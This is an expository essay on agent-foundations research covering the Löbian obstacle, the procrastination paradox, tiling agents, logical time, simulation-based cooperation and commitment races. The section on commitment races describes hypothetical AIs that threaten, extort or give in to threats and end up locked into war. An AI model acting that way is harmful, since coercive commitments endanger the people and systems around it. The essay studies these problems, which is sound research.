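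Researchers call this problem Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge, who thought that nobody could predict in detail what a much smarter mind would do. A novice who hands her chess game to a grandmaster cannot predict the moves, since she could then play them herself, but she can still expect to win. Backward induction, a standard method of planning, does not allow this kind of trust. It works out the last choice first, then the one before it, so the agent must know what it would do in every later situation before it makes its first move. *Vingean Reflection*, a workshop summary of open problems, defines a Vingean agent as one that can choose without planning all its later actions. Any agent with limited computing power probably has to choose this way.

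### The Löbian obstacle

The simplest models of such trust use agents that act only on proofs. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed that Löb's theorem, the source of the spurious proof in the five-and-ten problem, prevents such an agent from proving that whatever its later self proves in the same proof system is true.

Suppose an agent has a goal *G* and reasons in a formal system *T*. It performs an act *b* only if it has proved in *T* that if it does *b*, then *G* holds. The agent is considering whether to hand over to a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system, but has more time and information.

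1. By reading the successor's source code, the agent can prove that the successor will do *b* only after finding a proof in *T* of "if *b*, then *G*".
2. To approve the handover, the agent has to prove that *G* will hold whatever the successor does.
3. Step 1 establishes only that the successor will have a proof. To conclude that *G* will hold, the agent needs the following for every act *b* the successor might perform:

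$$\Box_T(b \to G) \to (b \to G)$$

4. By Löb's theorem, *T* can prove this for a particular *b* only if it can already prove "if *b*, then *G*".
5. The agent can therefore approve the successor only by checking each of its possible acts in advance, which is the work it wanted to hand over.

Adding the missing trust to *T* as an axiom does not help. If *T* could prove, for every sentence, that the sentence is true if *T* proves it, then *T* could prove this for "0 = 1", and by Löb's theorem it would prove that 0 = 1. A successor with a stronger system is no easier to trust, because the stronger system proves everything *T* proves.

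The obstacle also affects an agent's trust in its past self. In *Vingean Reflection*, an agent proves a theorem, runs out of memory, and writes the theorem in a notebook. A week later it reads the entry and infers that it once had a proof, but it cannot infer that the theorem is true. Nik Weaver proposed that the agent should treat "this is provable", or "it is provable that this is provable", as equally good grounds for action as the theorem itself, without adding the theorem to its beliefs. This makes the notebook usable but does not solve the original problem of trusting a successor.

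An agent with a strict safety requirement may prefer to destroy itself, because it cannot prove that its future self will be safe.

### Successors with weaker axioms

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's obstacle disappears if each successor uses a weaker system than its predecessor. Let *T*₀ be Peano arithmetic (PA), and let each further system add the axiom that everything the previous one proves is true:

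$$T_{k+1} = T_k + \text{“whatever } T_k \text{ proves is true”}$$

An agent that uses *T*₃ can trust a successor that uses *T*₂, which can trust one that uses *T*₁, and so on. The agent that uses *T*₀ cannot trust even a successor that uses *T*₀.

This solution is sound, but the first agent has to fix the number of handovers in advance. Each successor can also prove less than the agent that built it, although a handover is usually meant to produce a better reasoner. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* notes that the same restriction looks like a major problem for a person building an intelligent machine. The practical loss might be small at first, since an agent could start with *T*₁₀₀₀ and rarely need the theorems it gives up. But a program that revises itself whenever it learns something could use up its thousand levels.

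### The procrastination paradox

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found an infinite sequence of consistent systems, each of which proves that the next one is sound, so no system has to prove its own soundness. Agents that use these systems can keep handing control to successors forever, but they may never do what they set out to do.

Suppose the goal is for someone to press a button at some time, no matter when. At each step *t* = 0, 1, 2, … a single agent *A*ₜ either presses the button or waits and hands over to *A*ₜ₊₁. Each agent waits if it can prove that someone will press the button later, and otherwise presses it. Let *W*ₜ be the sentence "someone presses the button at step *t* or later". Agent *A*ₜ reasons as follows:

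1. My successor will press the button unless it proves *W*ₜ₊₂, which means that someone will press it after my successor's turn.
2. If my successor presses it, *W*ₜ₊₁ is true.
3. If my successor waits, it has proved *W*ₜ₊₂. Whatever my successor proves is true, so *W*ₜ₊₂ is true, and therefore so is *W*ₜ₊₁.
4. In both cases *W*ₜ₊₁ is true, so I can wait.

Every agent can reason in this way, so every agent waits and no one ever presses the button.

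The false premise, in step 3, is that whatever the successor proves is true. The successor has proved that someone will press the button after its turn, but no one does. Each agent's only reason for confidence is that the next agent is confident. An ordinary proof by induction would need a base case, which here would be an agent that is bound to press the button.

Suppose the agents have a deadline. Step 10 is the last chance to press the button, and every agent knows it. *A*₁₀ cannot prove that someone will press the button later, so it presses the button itself. *A*₉ can prove that *A*₁₀ will do this, so it correctly decides to wait, as does every earlier agent. The agents still procrastinate, but the button is pressed at step 10. They need only a finite number of levels of trust, so they can use the weakening systems described above. According to a comment on *Relating modal polymorphism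 to PA with soundness*, neither the Löbian obstacle nor the procrastination paradox arises in such a finite chain.

Without a deadline, the problem is the infinite chain of trust itself. In *The Procrastination Paradox*, Yudkowsky reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong that in any infinite series of systems that extend Peano arithmetic and each prove the next one sound, every system has only "nonstandard" models. These models satisfy the axioms but contain extra "numbers" larger than 0, 1, 2 and every other ordinary number. The agents' proofs that someone will press the button are therefore consistent, because in such a model someone presses it at a step numbered by one of these extra numbers, though no such step ever arrives.

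People see at once that someone has to press the button at an actual time. A formal account of reasoning that misses this is incomplete, even if one can reasonably object that real agents don't have infinite time and that many methods of decision-making fail in infinite problems. Discounting would remove the paradox. If pressing the button at step *t* is worth 0.9ᵗ, each step of waiting loses a tenth of the remaining value, so the first agent should press it immediately. But discounting changes the goal, because it makes a civilisation that flourishes for a very long time and then dies out almost as good as one that flourishes forever, which not everyone accepts.

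### Trust for goals of avoidance

An agent can have an endless line of successors if it needs to trust them only to avoid something. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, presents a construction developed with Paul Christiano, in which each system proves only that the next one is consistent:

$$T_n := \text{PA} + \big[\psi(n) \to \text{Con}(T_{n+1})\big]$$

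Con(*T*) means that *T* is consistent, and *ψ*(*n*) means that the number *n* does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. For any particular *n*, PA can prove *ψ*(*n*) by a mechanical check, so *T*ₙ proves that *T*ₙ₊₁ is consistent. But PA cannot prove *ψ*(*n*) for all *n* at once, because that would prove that ZFC is consistent. Because of this gap, a Löbian argument cannot show that the whole sequence is inconsistent. If ZFC is consistent, all the systems are sound.

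For a goal such as "never destroy the world", the earlier agent can trust its successor's proofs if it has proved that the successor's system is consistent. Suppose the system proved that the world would never be destroyed, but the successor destroyed it at step 40. The construction assumes that a computer could simulate the world, so a finite calculation could show what happens at step 40. The system would therefore also prove that the world was destroyed, which would contradict its first proof and make it inconsistent.

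This argument does not work for "someone will press the button at some time". If no one ever presses the button, that sentence is false, but no single step refutes it, so a consistent system can still prove it. The agents therefore cannot use this kind of trust to justify waiting indefinitely, though they can use it for "someone will press the button by step 10", which a finite calculation can check.

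Each of Fallenstein's systems proves slightly less than the one before, but from some point on they all have the same strength by a standard measure. The line of successors can therefore continue without losing more and more strength.

A related proposal, model polymorphism, makes trust depend on the time step. According to *Vingean Reflection*, it overcomes both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, but an agent that uses it trusts an exact copy of itself only about future decisions. If the agent sees a copy work through a difficult problem and choose an act, it cannot save time by choosing the same act now.

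This limitation may be partly desirable. A commenter on the summary imagines Omega, the reliable predictor of counterfactual mugging, telling an agent which act the agent is about to perform. If the agent reasoned that it only performs safe acts, it would conclude that any such act was safe and perform it. The summary's answer is that an agent should imitate a copy only if the copy made the decision by itself, or if a chain of imitation leads back to one that did. As with pressing the button, some agent must actually check the act.

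### Probabilities instead of proofs

Few real agents act only on formal proofs. In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) concede that formal logic is a poor tool for reasoning about the physical world, but they consider it a natural one for reasoning about a successor's source code, especially when a program needs to be very confident before it changes itself. General impossibility results rarely stop engineers from proving useful facts about particular programs, so the Löbian obstacle may matter less in practice than in theory. But checking one property of a finished program is easier than justifying trust in all the conclusions it will ever reach.

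Fallenstein and Soares also expect many of the same difficulties to appear in systems that do not use proofs, and one attempt to replace proofs with probabilities supports them. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* introduced Christiano's system as a new approach to building successors that trust as much mathematics as the original agent. The system can reason about its own probabilities with any finite precision, but not exactly. If its probability for a sentence *φ* lies strictly between *a* and *b*, it is certain of this:

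$$a < \mathbb{P}(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbb{P}\big(a < \mathbb{P}(\varphi) < b\big) = 1$$

This small imprecision avoids the contradictions that come from exact self-knowledge. It does not avoid the procrastination paradox, as Fallenstein and Soares note.

A simpler model with reflective oracles, which answer at random on a boundary, shows how probabilities can produce the same failure. Let *b*ₜ be the oracle's probability that some agent presses the button at step *t* or later. Agent *A*ₜ must press if *b*ₜ₊₁ is below 1, and otherwise may do either. Suppose some *b*ₜ were below 1. Then *b*ₜ₊₁ would be below 1 too, because it covers one fewer chance to press. But then *A*ₜ would press, making *b*ₜ equal to 1, a contradiction. So every *b*ₜ must be 1, and every agent is free to wait. Assigning probability 1 to a press is a fixed point for the oracle, even if no agent ever presses.

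Logical inductors, the market-like reasoners that learn about mathematics over time, have a more useful form of self-trust. Garrabrant and colleagues proved a theorem that says roughly

$$\mathbb{P}_n\big(\varphi \mid \mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

where *f*(*n*) is some day later than day *n*, and the sign ≳ allows an error that shrinks to zero as *n* grows. Suppose *φ* says that a certain distant digit of π is 7. If the inductor supposes today that it will give *φ* a probability above 0.9 next month, then under that supposition it gives *φ* a probability of about 0.9 or more today. It does not need to know how next month's calculation will turn out, so this is a Vingean kind of trust. (The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "above *p*" with a gradual one, for the same reason that traders' orders must vary continuously with prices.)

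Like the theorem on self-undermining sentences, this one describes only the long run. It also concerns only beliefs, so an agent may trust its later self's opinion about π without any assurance that the later self will have the same goals or act sensibly on its beliefs. The inequality alone does not rule out procrastination, since it would hold even if every self in a series were certain that someone would press the button.

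### Agents that endorse their successors

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask when an agent that maximises expected utility would not want to change its later self. They say that a set of properties "tiles" if an agent with those properties has no motive to alter them, as one tile repeats across a floor. They want to know whether an AI would keep its safety properties and when people could justifiably trust its decisions. Causal decision theory does not tile, as the conflicting plans it produces in Newcomb's problem show.

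Updateless decision theory was designed to avoid such conflicts, and its second version, which chooses a whole policy at once, has a short tiling proof. The proof assumes a fair environment, where results depend only on the agent's outward behaviour. Suppose a robot can rewire itself to turn left later. It could instead pretend to rewire itself and turn left when the time came. The two policies are equally good in a fair environment, so the robot never strictly prefers one that involves rewiring.

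Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because the agent has chosen every later act in advance and so has no unpredictable successor to trust. They therefore turn to the first version of the theory, which chooses its response to each observation separately. Suppose this agent could perform an act *m* that forces its later self to do *c*. Let *m̂* be an act that looks the same but changes nothing, and let *a*\* be the best act available now that involves no self-modification. The proof compares their expected utilities:

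$$\begin{aligned} E(u \mid m) &= E(u \mid \hat{m} \text{ now, } c \text{ later})\\ &\le E(u \mid a^* \text{ now, whatever the rule selects later})\\ &= E(u \mid a^*) \end{aligned}$$

The opening equation is a fairness assumption. It treats forcing the later self to do *c* as equivalent to the later self doing *c* anyway. The inequality requires the agent to expect that its rule will select a later act at least as good as any it could specify now, and that its present and later choices will fit together. The final equation holds because the agent knows that its later self will follow the rule. The agent can therefore trust its later self without being able to predict which act the rule will select.

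The assumption about how good the later choice will be is very strong. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing the value of your next chess move before you know what the move is. An agent with limited computing power would often have to think through the position to know this. The theorem also covers only modifications that change the response to a single observation, but most changes to a program's code would affect many responses. The proof shows only that the agent does not prefer to modify itself, so the agent may be indifferent.

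A more realistic theorem would have to cover agents that are unsure what their own calculations will show. Demski and colleagues propose starting from logical induction. They want an updateless agent to use what it learns later unless it has a specific reason not to, so that it isn't stuck with an inductor's unreliable early beliefs. They illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging.

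In the variant, the agent pays $10 on heads to receive $100 on tails. The coin has an unknown bias, and the agent watches some practice tosses first. Suppose Omega considers only what the agent would do after the tosses it actually saw. If those tosses suggest that heads has probability *h*, paying is worth 100(1 − *h*) − 10*h* dollars, so the agent should pay only if *h* is below 10/11. If Omega instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should pay regardless of what the practice tosses show. An updateless agent uses the evidence from the tosses if and only if Omega takes it into account.

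It is not clear how to extend this to knowledge gained by thinking, because thinking for longer is not an observation in the usual sense. Demski and colleagues suggest treating the agent's entire state of belief as its observation. An ordinary logical inductor cannot do this, because on any day it has prices for only finitely many sentences, and a full description of its beliefs is longer than any of them. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that can assign probabilities to such descriptions. Demski and colleagues conjecture that this inductor, with some further conditions on its beliefs, would support a more realistic tiling theorem, but they have not proved one.

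## Logical time: the order in which computations depend on one another

In Newcomb's problem and others like it, the predictor makes a prediction before the agent chooses, but the prediction depends on what the agent will choose. Logical time is an informal way to describe this dependence. One computation is later than another in logical time if it depends on the other's result.

*In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) gives the example of a chess player who considers moving her bishop. She plays the game out in her head, loses in several moves, and leaves the bishop where it is. Nobody plays the imagined game on a board, but it is logically earlier than her real move because that move depends on how the imagined game ended.

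Logical time differs from clock time and from the order in which an agent learns things. When Parfit's hitchhiker decides whether to pay, he already knows that he got his ride, but the driver's decision is logically later than his if she based it on what he would do. Mathematical facts have no dates, and a student may learn a theorem years before the lemma its proof uses.

Garrabrant uses this order to divide the world into what an agent observes, what it controls and what is independent of it. Someone who computed every fact in the universe, one at a time, could compute the independent facts before or after the agent's choice, since neither result would change the other. Logical time therefore leaves many pairs of facts unordered.

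In Demski's own, subtler reading of the hitchhiker, the driver is Paul Ekman, a psychologist known for reading faces, who predicts from experience with other people. The hitchhiker resembles those people, so what Ekman learned from their faces applies to him too. According to Demski, the prediction is reliable because a much earlier logical fact governs how expressions relate to behaviour.

Whether the hitchhiker controls the prediction therefore depends on how the predictor works, as in Newcomb's problem. If the driver simulates him, her decision depends on his, but if she relies on what she knows about other people, the two decisions look more like effects of a common cause.

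### Ordering facts by proof length

Demski illustrates logical time with a toy model, a program that proves every theorem of some formal system, starting with the shortest proofs. The logical time of a fact is when the program proves it. If program *B* runs program *A* and uses the output, the obvious proof of what *B* returns contains a proof of what *A* returns, so *B*'s result tends to come later.

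The model only roughly represents dependence. It puts all provable facts in a single sequence, including facts that have nothing to do with each other. The sequence also depends on the choice of formal system, since making a theorem an axiom moves it to the front.

Proof length also suggests a rule for counterfactuals, which Garrabrant proposed as an informal conjecture. Let *ℓ* be the length of a sentence's shortest proof. The conjecture is that *ψ* really would follow from *φ* if

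$$\ell(\varphi \to \psi) \ll \ell(\varphi \to \neg\psi)$$

For an act that the agent provably won't perform, both conditionals are provable, and the rule trusts whichever proof is much shorter.

The troll-free example in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* shows where this goes wrong. Act 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent and 0 if it is not, and the agent performs it only if it can prove in PA that it yields 10. As at the troll's bridge, PA instead proves that act 1 would yield 0. The proof supposes that the agent performs act 1, infers that its search for a proof succeeded, and concludes that PA must be inconsistent. The mistake is the first inference, from the act back to the search that caused it. This inference is logically valid, but an intervention in a causal graph would rule it out by cutting the arrow from the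 search to the act.

Favoring shorter proofs would still lead the agent to the wrong answer. If the agent considers only proofs up to length *n*, the length of the misleading proof grows roughly as the logarithm of *n*, while any proof that act 1 yields 10 must be longer than *n*.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* proposes a repaired version of the conjecture, but that version also has a counterexample. *Counterfactual Induction* builds proof-length counterfactuals into a variant of logical induction, replacing probabilities with a more general kind of number. This gives definite answers about impossible situations, though not necessarily the answers we want.

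### Predictors with a stronger logic

An agent can also be mistaken about whether a prediction is earlier than its choice. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes a case based on a model by Vladimir Slepnev. The agent can search all proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), however long. The predictor searches only proofs up to a large length *N*, but it uses the ZFC axioms of set theory, which can prove that everything PA proves is true. The predictor fills the opaque box if it finds a proof that the agent will take one box. The agent looks for a proof that some act pays $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, then nothing, and performs the first act for which it finds one.

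1. The predictor's search is finite, so PA can trace it and prove how it ends.
2. If the box is full, PA proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000, so the agent takes both.
3. If the box is empty, PA proves that taking both pays $1,000 and cannot prove that any act pays more, so the agent takes both.
4. ZFC has a short proof of all this. The predictor finds it and leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

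To the agent, the prediction looks like any other finite calculation whose result it can check before choosing. It cannot see that the result depends on its choice, because that would require trusting ZFC, and PA cannot prove that ZFC is consistent. From outside, we can see the dependence and that an agent would do better if it acted as if it controlled the prediction.

The outcome changes if the agent and the predictor exchange logics, so that the agent searches proofs in ZFC up to length *N* and the predictor searches all proofs in PA. The agent can then prove that PA proves "the agent takes one box" if and only if the agent does take one box. It can therefore prove that one-boxing pays $1,000,000. It cannot prove that any act pays $1,001,000, so it takes one box, and the predictor fills that box.

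A commenter points out that the PA agent may be right to take both boxes, since it doesn't know that the predictor's logic is consistent. But that uncertainty should leave it unsure what one-boxing would pay. Instead, it proves that one-boxing would pay nothing, the same kind of misplaced certainty that stopped the agent from crossing the troll's bridge.

Demski describes two dimensions of logical time in the PA agent's case. The agent is later in proof length, because it can search longer proofs, and the predictor is later in logical strength. *Agent Simulates Predictor using Second-Level Oracles* obtains the same two outcomes with oracles that answer questions no program can answer.

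In logical induction, more computing time has roughly the same effect as stronger axioms, because a logical inductor eventually learns to predict what stronger logics will prove. Inductors can also predict agents that think for much longer than they do, provided those agents settle into a pattern. They base these predictions on what similar agents did in similar situations, without running the longer computation.

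Such a prediction can always be wrong. Demski argues that this chance of error breaks the circle in which an agent and its predictor each come after the other, because the agent that thinks longer always adds a little information that the prediction lacked. Pure logic has a similar risk, since anyone who predicts by adopting stronger axioms might adopt inconsistent ones.

An agent can also avoid the PA agent's mistake by deciding earlier. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski runs a logical inductor for a short time and has it choose a policy, which the agent then follows regardless of what it learns later. At that early stage, the inductor may be unable to tell what the prediction is, but it can have learned that the predictor is usually right, and so choose one-boxing. A commenter on Chris_Leong's *One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* (2018) adds that committing early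 lets even predictors with little computing power work out what the agent will do. However, the policy may be bad if the inductor's early beliefs are wrong.

### One-shot games as repeated games

Demski concludes that in logical time, all games are iterated games. An agent can predict how a game will go by studying similar games that are small enough to work through, such as the same game between players who have had less time to think. The agent's choice then comes logically after those smaller games, much as the tenth round of a repeated game comes after the first nine.

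If he is right, players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma can use strategies designed for repeated play, such as tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Players who see cooperation in the smaller games can then cooperate in the real one.

Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) prove a result of this kind in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*. Two AI agents face a prisoner's dilemma, and a device first shows them a simulation of themselves playing it. After watching only one simulation, the agents still defect, because they know that they are real and that their choices can no longer influence each other.

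The result changes if the simulated agents also watch a simulation, whose agents watch another, and so on, with a 1% chance at each level that the device does not run another. An agent then cannot tell whether it is real or a simulation being watched by another copy of itself. Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated one. The deepest simulation starts last but corresponds to the first round of the repeated game.

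Suppose each agent cooperates unless some simulation it has watched shows a defection, and only the real agents' choices earn money. With the payoffs of the twin case, an agent that has seen nothing but cooperation is real with probability 0.01. If it is real, it gains $1,000 by defecting. If it is simulated, the agents above it will see the defection and defect in turn, so the real agent will get $1,000 instead of $1,000,000. Defecting therefore has an expected cost of

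$$0.99 \times \$999{,}000 - 0.01 \times \$1{,}000 = \$989{,}000$$

Programs can get a similar effect without a shared device. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies what the simulation does. The random cooperation stops two such programs from simulating each other forever. If ε is 0.01, an opponent that always defects earns an average of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, which is what a two-boxer expects against a predictor that is right 99% of the time.

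This design fails with three players. A program that simulates both opponents starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, and each of those does the same, so the process may never end. A program that simulates one opponent at random can be unable to identify whom to punish. If player 1 sees player 2 defect, player 2 may have defected unprovoked or may have been punishing player 3 for a defection in a deeper simulation.

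Cooper and colleagues solve this by having each program randomly draw its position in the imagined sequence of rounds. A program in the first round acts at once, and one in a later round simulates all the players in earlier rounds. When the programs share a source of random numbers, they can sustain almost any outcome that players could in a repeated game. Without a shared source, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach every outcome that programs can reach by comparing each other's source code.

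These theorems are about agents that run one another. Demski's claim also covers agents that only reason about similar games, but the argument for those agents is still informal. The single-simulation case also suggests that a player has a reason to cooperate only if its choice may influence someone else's. An agent is in the same position as a player in the last round if it is sure that nobody will think after it.

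Learning from the smaller games does not guarantee cooperation either. Demski reports that agents built on logical induction learn to predict each other and end up in roughly a correlated equilibrium, where no player gains by being the only one to depart from what a shared signal recommends. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. These agents consider only the payoff of the present decision and ignore that it belongs to a series others will learn from, which makes them do worse in the present decision too.

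### Too many equilibria

Even players who treat a game as repeated may not cooperate, because repeated games have a huge number of equilibria. The folk theorem is a family of results showing, roughly, that patient players can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each of them more than the others could limit them to. In the twin case, a player can always secure $1,000 by defecting, so almost any division that leaves both players above $1,000 can be stable. Defecting in every round is also an equilibrium.

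In some equilibria, one agent extorts the other. In Kovarik and colleagues' example, one agent insists on defecting against a cooperating partner whenever the number of simulations the two have watched is divisible by 10, and threatens to defect permanently if the partner refuses. About a tenth of the time the partner gets nothing, but it still averages roughly $900,000, so it does better by submitting than by refusing.

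Demski, following the game theorist Yoav Shoham and his colleagues, attributes the difficulty to the fact that players in a repeated game learn and teach at the same time. A tit-for-tat player both responds to its partner and trains its partner to cooperate. No one has a good account of how to pursue both aims at once. Repeating the whole game many times to find the best strategy doesn't help, because players who remember the earlier repetitions are playing a longer repeated game. Logical time therefore explains how cooperation in a one-shot game could be rational, but it doesn't give agents a way to reach it.

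### Why an agent may want to be earlier

Being logically later is an advantage when it lets an agent predict its opponent. A rock-paper-scissors player who can work out what her opponent will throw always wins. If both players try to predict each other, each is trying to be logically later than the other.

In the game of chicken, being later is a handicap. Two drivers race towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with *A*'s first:

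| | *B* swerves | *B* goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| *A* swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| *A* goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose *B* can predict *A* perfectly, and *A* knows this. If *B* foresees that *A* will go straight, *B* swerves, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. If *B* foresees that *A* will swerve, *B* goes straight. *A* therefore goes straight and wins 1, and *B* loses 1 because of its foresight. *A* doesn't need to be clever to win, since *B* would also swerve for a driverless car with a brick on the accelerator.

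*B* would have done better to commit to going straight without looking, as long as *A* was going to look. But if both drivers commit without looking, they crash and lose 10 each. Drivers who cannot predict each other can do much better. If each goes straight 10% of the time, going straight is worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 and swerving is also worth −0.1, so neither can gain by changing, and they crash in one game out of 100.

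Dai worried about this kind of race between updateless agents. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that such races are a danger for any agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. These agents do not care whether their present options result from a threat, so they give in to credible threats unless their reputation matters enough. They will also threaten anyone likely to give in without retaliating. An agent that commits first can therefore control what the others do.

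"First" here refers to logical time rather than clock time. Each agent learns about the others along its own timeline and gives way to whatever commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. Two agents living centuries apart could race in this sense if each can work out how the other thinks.

Kokotajlo adds that this race gives agents a reason to commit while they know less. They would all benefit from thinking longer first, but each one benefits from committing before the others. Even an agent with good intentions can then make a disastrous commitment. In his example, two AIs resolve early on to punish bullies severely, but they have slightly different ideas of what a fair demand is. When they meet many years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

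Two agents can each follow a reasonable bargaining principle and still fail to agree. Suppose they have 100 units to divide, the second can use at most 50, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them 50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get, which is about 67 for the first and 33 for the second. If the first agent has committed to the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and the second to the Nash solution, each regards the other as demanding too much, and their demands total about 117 units, so they get nothing.

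One objection is that intelligent agents would foresee this and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo agrees that they would weigh the value of further thought but argues that the pressure to be first would still make them commit too soon. Another objection is that threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that they do happen, especially in anarchy, and that an AI could bind itself far more credibly than a person by altering its own code. He is not certain that the problem is serious.

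Updateless choice does not obviously avoid the race to decide first. An updateless agent can adopt a policy of waiting and responding to what it learns, so it can decide early and still use later information. But the best way to respond depends on the other agent's policy, and if that agent is updateless too, each has to choose its policy without seeing the other's. Choosing a whole policy is also harder than choosing one act, and the race leaves less time to do it.

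### Whether agents share one logical time

Demski warns readers not to take logical time too seriously. He offers it as a source of intuitions and is interested in defining it formally only through formal theories of logical causality. He says the notion adds nothing formally to such a theory. The order can be worked out from which facts depend on which, and calling a fact "later" does not reveal those dependencies. He likes the name because it is paradoxical. Logical truths are timeless, but any system has to prove them in some order.

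Agents may also disagree about the order. According to a commenter called dranorter, the term "logical time" first appealed to its inventors because of a case in which Ekman has already caught a hitchhiker lying. Repeating the promise won't help the hitchhiker, because he is still the person who had to lie a moment ago. He has to show that he has learned from the version of the encounter in which he died in the desert, and that more thinking during the drive won't change his mind again. This would be fairly easy if he and Ekman imagined the same series of earlier encounters, since he could prove it by mentioning a detail from them. But agents may be unable to share an imaginary history, or may have no incentive to. In the game of chicken, each driver wants to be earlier in logical time, and they crash if both act as though they are.

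Two decisions may also depend on each other, which no ordering can represent. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* lists four possible relations between decisions *A* and *B*: neither depends on the other, only *A* depends on *B*, only *B* depends on *A*, or each depends on the other. Demski leaves open whether logical time can contain loops.

Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, has suggested ordering the stages of a computation by how much detail they settle. Computer scientists often describe an unfinished computation by what it has established so far. For a program that prints the digits of π, these descriptions include 3, 3.1 and 3.14, and each comes later in the order than those it refines. The descriptions 3.1 and 2.7 have no order between them because neither refines the other.

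Newcomb's problem then becomes a puzzle with two blanks, one for the act and one for the box. If the agent's reasoning leads it to take one box, the solution develops like this:

$$(?,\ ?) \;\to\; (\text{one box},\ ?) \;\to\; (\text{one box},\ \text{full})$$

The act comes first in logical time, regardless of when each event happens, because no one can determine the box's contents without it. Nesov at first thought this order belonged to the method of solving the problem, not to the situation itself. In 2022 he added that he had come to take it more seriously, and that perhaps agents should reason this way.

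Ordering by detail doesn't always lead to an answer. If each twin will do whatever the other does, the puzzle starts at (?, ?) and stays there, because neither blank can be filled in before the other. The procedure never reaches mutual cooperation or mutual defection, even though both would satisfy the conditions.

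## Causal loops in decision problems

Twins who each wait to copy the other form a causal loop, a chain of dependence that leads from something back to itself. A causal graph has no cycles, so it cannot contain such a chain. Garrabrant spent several years trying to remove these loops from decision theory. He explained why in *Saving Time*, a 2021 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies AI safety. He suspects that many of the loops arise because people confuse a rough description of something with a detailed one.

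### The argument of "Saving Time"

Garrabrant's shortest definition of agency is "agency is time travel". He means that an agent lets the future affect the past. A gardener waters her seedlings in May for the sake of tomatoes in August, so in a sense the tomatoes explain the watering. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Time is causality. One thing is earlier than another, in the sense that matters here, if it is causally upstream.
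2. An agent models the consequences of its possible acts and chooses an act because of them. In that sense, the consequences cause the act.
3. The act also causes the consequences in the ordinary way, so each comes before the other.
4. Giving each viewpoint its own order of events resolves some of these conflicts, but not all of them.
5. In the problem cases, whatever comes first is less detailed than what comes last. The gardener's idea of a good crop comes before the watering, and the actual crop, with its exact number of tomatoes, comes after it.
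6. The loops might therefore disappear if a coarse description could have a different place in time from a refined description of the same thing.
7. Causal graphs cannot represent this, so we need another theory of time.

Step 2 is weak if we take it literally. The gardener's *model* of August causes the watering, and she would water the seedlings even if slugs were going to eat every plant. Filan, in *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, an interview on his podcast, raises a similar problem with a player of the board game Go. If the player's expectations were a function of what actually happens, the arrows would form a loop:

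$$\text{what happens} \to \text{what the player expects} \to \text{the move} \to \text{what happens}$$

Garrabrant answers that he would not draw the first arrow. If anything, an arrow should run from the expectation to what happens, and when the expectation is only a noisy guess, there may be no arrow. Ordinary planning is therefore only figuratively time travel. A loop becomes a serious possibility when something earlier is reliably tied to something later, as an accurate prediction is to the event it predicts.

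Other loops appear only because a diagram leaves out time. For example, a room's temperature and its heater each control the other. If we use separate variables for each minute, the arrows run from the temperature at 12:00 to the heater at 12:00 and then to the temperature at 12:01, and no path leads back. Adding times does not resolve Newcomb's problem as easily.

### Two orders in Newcomb's problem

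Someone who simulates Newcomb's problem atom by atom works out what is in the boxes before working out what the agent does. But the atoms also make up an agent, whose decision comes before the filling of the boxes in logical time. Garrabrant thinks this agent should not choose as if it could change nothing.

The physical and logical orders conflict, but they do not form a loop. In a loop, the contents of the opaque box would have to affect the choice, and the agent chooses without knowing them. The choice does not necessarily depend on the filling just because the predictor fills the box on Monday and the agent chooses on Tuesday. Garrabrant told Filan that the problem feels loopy only because physical time and logical time run in opposite directions. If the predictor is perfect, he would treat what the agent does as a single fact that affects both the filling and the taking of the box.

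### Defying a visible prediction

A real loop can appear when the agent learns the prediction before it acts. Suppose the predictor has to announce what the agent will do. Let *q* be the announcement and *a*(*q*) the act that the agent performs after hearing it. The announcement is accurate only if *q* = *a*(*q*), so it has to be a fixed point, like the self-confirming forecasts of a bank run. Whether one exists depends on the agent's rule:

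| The agent's rule | Announcements that would come true |
|---|---|
| Take one box whatever the predictor announces | "One box" |
| Take both boxes whatever the predictor announces | "Both boxes" |
| Do what the predictor announces | Either |
| Do the opposite | Neither |

The contrary agent in the last row is easy to program. A predictor may know exactly how the agent would respond to each announcement and still have no true prediction to announce. The chicken rule applies the same method to proofs, since an agent that follows it responds to any proof that it will not perform some act by performing that act.

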